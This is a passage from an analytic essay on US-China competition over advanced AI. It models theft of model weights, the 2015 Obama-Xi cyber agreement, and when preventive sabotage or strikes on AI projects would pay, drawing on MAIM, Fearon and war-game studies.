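Which of these happens may depend on whether hardening delays research or only costs money. A leader six months ahead with weak defences can expect to lose 1.8 months of its lead to a single theft attempt. A country at parity, with a four-month lead in one layer, can expect to lose 1.2 months. Security measures that deterred the thief but delayed research by a month and a half would therefore be worthwhile for the leader but not for the country at parity. This holds whatever a month is worth, because the loss and the delay are both measured in months. But if the measures cost only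 money, they are better value in a close race, where each month they protect is worth more.

### Why both sides might want a ban

Two-way theft could leave both countries worse off. In the parity example with weak defences, each attempt saves the thief 1.2 months on average, worth 12, and costs 8. If only relative position matters, whatever one side gains the other loses.

| | China doesn't steal | China steals |
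|---|---|---|
| The United States doesn't steal | 0 for both | United States −12, China 4 |
| The United States steals | United States 4, China −12 | −8 for both |

Each country does better by stealing, whatever the other does. So both steal and each ends up with −8, though each would get zero if neither stole. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and many people see the race to build advanced AI the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, because they think racing is so risky that even the winner would end up worse off. The dilemma fits theft better than it fits the race, because theft is a less extreme case.

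A ban would be worth 8 to each side if both kept it. Each side could try to enforce it by threatening to resume stealing if the other cheated, but the threat would be believable only if both were vulnerable to theft. If American defences were weak and Chinese ones strong, stealing would gain the United States 4 and lose it 8, whatever China did. The United States would then have to threaten something else, as it did in 2015.

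### The agreement of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. In the official transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), Obama said that the United States didn't do this anyway, so by his account it gave up nothing.

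Obama relied on other threats. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. Obama said he would watch whether "words [were] followed by actions". The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* describes a planned twice-yearly dialogue to review how promptly and how well they responded.

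FireEye provided the best public evidence on compliance. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it identified 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 were against American targets. The number of intrusions active each month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

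Much of the decline came before the agreement. FireEye dates its start to mid-2014. One of the company's staff wrote in The Cipher Brief that there were just over 30 active operations in early 2015 and about two dozen before the agreement. If these figures are comparable with the monthly ones, roughly two-thirds of the decline preceded the agreement. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure, and treats the agreement as one event among many. Lawfare interprets the same data more favourably to the agreement, emphasising a rapid drop in theft from American companies after it was announced.

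The hacking continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, though FireEye didn't see them take any data. FireEye could count only the break-ins that its own customers and sensors revealed, and the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might simply have become stealthier.

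By 2018 American officials thought China was breaking the agreement. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* reports that the administration made the accusation in March as it announced tariffs on China, which gave it a reason to stress the violations. According to Defense One (2018), William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said in July that the agreement had produced a "lull". Rob Joyce of the NSA told Reuters in November that he thought China was violating the agreement, but that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015.

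The agreement probably helped reduce theft for a year or two, on top of a decline that had other causes. It is much weaker evidence on whether a reciprocal ban would work, because the United States was ahead and claimed it had no theft to stop. FireEye's study also measured only Chinese hacking, so it wouldn't have detected violations by American agencies.

### What parity would change

If both countries were equally exposed to theft, both would have something to lose, which wasn't the case under the 2015 agreement, but cheating would be no easier to detect. Lawfare argues that private security companies can supply the proof of compliance that governments can't easily give each other. That worked in 2015 because American companies were watching American networks. A ban at parity would also need someone both governments trusted to watch Chinese networks.

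AI would also make an agreement harder to word. The 2015 agreement covered theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying. FireEye often couldn't tell the two apart without knowing what happened to the data, for instance when hackers took navigation technology with both civilian and military uses. A frontier model has commercial and military uses from the day it is finished, so either government could claim that it stole one for defence.

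A promise between governments also doesn't cover companies. Xi told Obama that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. Chinese companies that distil American models through false accounts might not break such an agreement even if their government knows, because knowing about the distillation isn't the same as supporting it. A useful ban would require each government to punish its own companies for breaking it.

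The ban also weakens over time if the race has a finish line. Near the end, a stolen month is worth most and each side has less to lose from the ban's collapse. In the example, a side that cheats once gains 4, but if the other side finds out and the ban collapses, each side loses 8 in every later round of theft. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss over ten remaining rounds is 8, twice the gain. Over four rounds it is 3.2, so cheating becomes worthwhile.

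Better defences would ease this problem. If both countries cut a thief's chance of success to 0.2, the gain from cheating once would fall from 4 to −4, and neither side would need to catch the other cheating. But if a close finish raised the value of a month from 10 to 50, the gain from a single theft would be 12 even against these defences.

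## Who would have reason to strike

Strong defences take away the gain from theft, but they may make the trailing country more afraid of losing. If it expects to fall far behind in AI and can't catch up by stealing, it might try to stop its rival's project instead. A preventive strike is sabotage or an armed attack meant to stop the project before it yields a decisive advantage. For example, hackers could quietly corrupt a training run.

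Most writing about such strikes concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody is known to have built it, so the evidence comes from theory, older rivalries and war games.

### The espionage dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country racing to build superintelligence is at risk from its rival whether or not its security works. The rival may keep pace by stealing research and weights, or may attack if its spies can't get in.

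People who favour racing to build superintelligence assume that the first country to succeed gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. On those assumptions, a follower that can't catch up faces a threat as serious as war. It might then risk a limited attack with hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war stays limited.

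Strict security could also make the attack easier. Cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would probably mean concentrating it in a few places, which the follower could destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the dilemma. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be little reason to race against that rival. The leader might hide its progress, but the rival can detect a large project from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or the rival might think it could win, which would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

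They conclude that both countries should hold back and think this is achievable because each would prefer restraint if it trusted the other. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. The threshold is this low because they assigned such a high value to mutual restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

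### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, so no country dares to try. They think the AI powers are already in this position because computing centres are hard to defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

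They set out an example of how a conflict might escalate:

- Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
- Stealing weights, or secretly spoiling training runs.
- Openly hacking computing centres or their power plants.
- Bombing them.
- Attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Stealing a model's weights ranks alongside covert sabotage, one step above ordinary spying. A victim that accepted this ranking would treat the theft of its best model as an attack on its AI project.

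Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to keep superpowers out. They say it could take years, American companies would lose many of their Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most of these companies, and the risk of escalation would rise. They recommend enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who leak for ideological reasons, which is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. The theory of deterrence by sabotage and the espionage dilemma therefore both imply that excellent security could make an attack more likely.

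### When a strike would pay

A simple condition shows how theft and attack are connected. Let L be the follower's loss if it falls decisively behind, and p the chance that theft keeps it close. If it relies on theft alone, it expects to lose (1 − p) × L. A strike with a chance z of success removes that fraction of the expected loss, but has a cost K, which includes the rival's retaliation. A strike therefore pays if

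z × (1 − p) × L > K

In the earlier formula for the return to theft, p was the chance that a theft succeeded. Here p is the chance that a theft succeeds and also keeps the follower close to the leader, so it will usually be lower.

Suppose z is 0.5, L is 100 and K is 30. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Chance that theft keeps the follower close | Gain from a strike before costs | Gain after costs |
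|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 |
| 0, because the follower gives up theft | 50 | 20 |

If the leader improves its security enough to cut p from 0.6 to 0.2, a strike that was unprofitable becomes profitable. A ban on theft would have an even larger effect if the follower complied and had no other way to stay close. A ban that might benefit both countries in an ordinary competition could therefore be dangerous in a race for a decisive advantage.

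But in this example, a strike is never worthwhile for the follower if L is below 60, even when theft is hopeless. Security can change whether the follower strikes only if the follower already believes that falling behind would be a disaster.

The leader can also make a strike less likely to succeed by spreading its work across many sites. If hardening concentrates the project and raises z to 0.7, a follower with little hope of theft gains 56 before costs. If dispersal lowers z to 0.3, the follower gains 24, which is less than the strike costs. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the whole AI industry more resilient, and dispersal is one way to do that, but more sites also give thieves more ways in.

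### Doubts about the threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack and tell who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage. AI improves in small steps, so it's hard to say which step should trigger a strike. The victim might also rebuild a ruined computing centre or move its training elsewhere.

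An attacker would also risk a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In effect, their objections are that z is lower and K is higher than a supporter of MAIM might assume.

A defender of the theory replied that some steps would be easy to recognise, such as setting thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people. The defender expected this process to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. That partly answers the objection about small steps, but a few months isn't long for a government to interpret ambiguous intelligence and decide whether to risk a war.

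In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that MAIM would lead each side to watch the other obsessively for the moment to attack. He would prefer that both governments promise not to strike each other's AI projects and make their own harder to disable.

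These objections are strongest against bombing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that if an attack has little downside, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to justify it. Suppose a covert attempt to spoil a training run has a 10% chance of preventing the loss and a downside of only 3. The expected gain would be 4 when p is 0.6 and 8 when p is 0.2, so the attempt would be worthwhile even for a follower that was good at stealing.

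Covert sabotage is therefore more likely than a missile strike, and might start sooner. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so the victim might never be sure that anyone had interfered. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less harm, so a saboteur might delay a project without stopping it.

### Security as a spur to racing

Better protection for model weights could also give countries more reason to race. If the loser can steal the winning model, the winner's lead doesn't last long. Strong security makes the lead last longer, so winning is more valuable and losing is worse.

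Suppose a lasting victory is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser, but a successful theft brings both back to zero. If theft succeeds with probability p, the expected difference between winning and losing is 200 × (1 − p). Better security that lowers p from 0.6 to 0.2 would then double the stakes of the race, from 80 to 160.

Weak security can also encourage haste. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as its advantage shrinks, and theft reduces that advantage. Better security could therefore speed up or slow down the race, depending on whether the leader cares more about the size of the prize or about how close its rival is.

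The argument applies better to governments than to companies. A company can earn a lot from the best model even if a foreign intelligence service has a copy. American developers raced hard despite weak defences, which suggests the prospect of theft did little to slow them.

### Today, under a Chinese lead and at parity

The table below keeps L at 100, K at 30 and z at 0.5, and counts lawful copying together with theft because both keep a follower close. At parity, it assumes that each country thinks it has an even chance of falling behind, which halves the gain from a strike.

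| Situation | Who might strike | Chance that copying keeps it close | Gain before costs | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead, weak American defences | China | 0.6 | 20 | No |
| American lead, strong American defences | China | 0.2 | 40 | Yes |
| Chinese lead, strong Chinese defences | United States | 0.2 | 40 | Yes |
| Chinese lead, best Chinese weights published | United States | 0.7 | 15 | No |
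| Parity, strong defences on both sides | Either | 0.2 | 20 | No |

The second row doesn't mean that China has reason to attack now that American companies are improving their defences. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a decisive defeat. American officials expected the United States to stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. If both sides still expect this, L is probably too small for a strike to be worthwhile at any level of security.

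Mueller gives another reason for China to hold back. China might be content to let Americans build advanced AI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy the research that Chinese spies wanted to collect.

The third row shows that if the security explanation is right and Chinese developers are hard to steal from, an American follower would have less hope of catching up through theft than China has today, and so more reason to strike. China's habit of publishing weights would reduce that danger, while its draft export controls could increase it. The American advantage in computing power should also reduce the danger. If it gave the United States an even chance of staying close without copying, the gain from a strike would fall from 40 to 20.

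At parity, both countries have a reason to wait because each hopes to win, but each may fear that the other will strike first. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how this fear could spiral. Each side expects its rival to attack if the rival believes the race is nearly over, so each is tempted to attack first.

Suppose a rival's attack would do 40 units of harm, and striking first would prevent it half the time. A country then gains from striking first if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to attack. Once either government reasons this way, the other has reason to think an attack on itself is more likely. Parity could therefore be safer than a clear lead while neither side fears an attack, but more dangerous once they do.

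### The leader's fear of being overtaken

A leading country may also strike if it expects to lose its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether countries might go to war to secure the benefits of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. Mueller also thinks the first country to build such AI might attack to stay ahead.

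The political scientist James Fearon explained the underlying problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is wasteful, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a country that is growing stronger can't easily prove that it will keep the deal once it is powerful enough to break it.

Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 a year for two years. One is declining and has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only 10% next year. The winner would take everything from then on, and each side would lose 20 by fighting.

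Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining country and 40 to the rising one. Both would do better with a deal that gave the declining country 130 over the two years and the rising country 70. But the rising country could hand over at most 100 in the first year, so the other 30 would have to wait until the second. By then the declining country would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so the rising country would have no reason to hand over the rest. The declining country fights because it can count on only 100 from peace, which is less than the 120 it expects from war.

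The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars are typically started by a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. One of his main examples is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growth.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States was the stronger side, but it didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A leading country's fear of a rising rival is therefore not enough to predict a war.

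For an AI leader, the strike condition replaces 1 − p with the chance that the follower will overtake it for good. With the same numbers, a strike is worthwhile if that chance is above 60%. Theft makes the leader's position worse, so weak security gives the leader more reason to strike and the follower less. If weak defences raised the chance of being overtaken from 0.3 to 0.5, the leader's gain from a strike would rise from 15 to 25, which is still too little to justify one.

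The United States also has less drastic ways to protect its lead than a strike, such as better security and limits on chip exports. If China led, it might feel less secure, because it would face a rival with far more computing power and might expect to lose its lead. Under Copeland's theory, this would give China more reason to strike than the United States has now.

### The war games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' observations from 43 sessions of an AI race game over four years. Katzke and Futerman report that trailing countries in the game regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought a trailing country would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence, because it might see the leader's use of transformative AI as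 a threat to its existence.

The games are evidence that people will consider an attack when they believe a rival is about to gain overwhelming power, but much weaker evidence of how often governments would attack. The players risked nothing, and the game assumed that transformative AI would arrive, which real leaders might doubt. The findings also come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled experiment. To test the espionage dilemma, the organisers could make theft easy in half the sessions and hard in the rest, then compare how often the followers attacked.

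### Are theft and attack alternatives?

Theft and attack often need the same access, though the espionage dilemma treats them as alternatives. A spy who can copy a model's weights may also be able to corrupt them.

If weak defences give hackers a 0.8 chance of successful sabotage, and theft has a 0.6 chance of keeping the follower close, the expected benefit of sabotage is 32, just enough to outweigh its downsides. If strong defences cut those chances to 0.3 and 0.2, the benefit falls to 24, which is not enough. In this example, better security makes an attack less attractive, contrary to what the dilemma implies.

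The dilemma applies more to missiles than to hacking, because a firewall can't stop a missile. A follower shut out of its rival's networks could no longer steal or sabotage by hacking, but it could still attack openly. That would probably bring much heavier retaliation. If K were 60 instead of 30, a strike with an even chance of success would never be worthwhile, even for a follower that had given up theft. So strong security is likely to provoke an attack only if the follower is desperate enough to accept something close to war.

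### Can a rival see the gap?

To have reason to strike, a follower also has to know that it is about to fall decisively behind. AI Frontiers warns that a government might misread a rival's stockpiling of chips for ordinary cloud services as a final sprint, or miss a real breakthrough in how models learn. American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although its developer was already known.

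With p at 0.2, a follower would need to be more than 75% sure that the leader was pulling decisively ahead before a strike was worthwhile. Strong security makes it harder to be that sure, which may discourage an attack. But it could also lead a frightened government to assume the worst, especially if its spies suddenly lost access they had relied on for years.

According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, so if the United States were behind, it might judge the gap less accurately than China does today. Published Chinese models would reveal only some of China's capabilities.

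### Would a lead be decisive?

Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no realistic way to rehearse them. The rival could add decoys, move its weapons or even hide some inside the attacker's territory. A huge economic advantage wouldn't be enough either. The United States is vastly richer than North Korea but would find it very hard to invade because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

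If Fearon is right, L may be large for companies and armies but much smaller for a nuclear state's survival, and a strike makes little sense. But he accepts that advanced AI could drive a costly and dangerous nuclear arms race. And a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could attack even if that fear was wrong.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI could provide a decisive advantage, that the United States was about to gain that advantage, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival thought the first claim was 80% likely, and each later claim was 80% likely given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three being true would be about 51%. The expected loss would then be about 51 instead of 100, too small to make any strike in the example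 worthwhile.

A leader can therefore reduce the danger by making its restraint believable, even without full proof. This is difficult because, as Fearon described in 1995, a promise made when two countries are roughly equal may mean little after one becomes far stronger. Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions can change with its power or personnel.

These disagreements help explain why estimates of the risk differ so much. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think preventive conflict is most likely, and RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette among those who think it is least likely.

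### Would stolen weights arrive in time?

Stealing models reassures the country that is behind only if the stolen models keep it close to the leader. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. When they wrote, the gap was about six months and models were improving at a manageable pace, so a stolen model would have stayed useful for some time.

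This could change if AI systems took over most AI research. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that, if progress accelerated, a short delay could become a large difference in ability. A model that took a thief three months to copy and get running might then be badly out of date. The thief would need continuing access to the leader's work, which is harder to keep secret than a single theft.

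Suppose a theft succeeds 60% of the time, but stolen weights arrive soon enough only half the time. The chance that theft keeps the follower close is then 0.3, and a strike gains 35 before costs. A strike would be unprofitable only if stolen weights arrived soon enough at least two-thirds of the time. Weak security might therefore stop protecting the leader from attack just as its lead began to matter most.

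China's shortage of chips would also limit what it could do with a stolen American model, so it might still fall behind in research even with the same weights. Even perfect access to American weights, then, might not remove China's reason to strike. The United States has far more chips, so a single successful theft could be enough to remove its reason.
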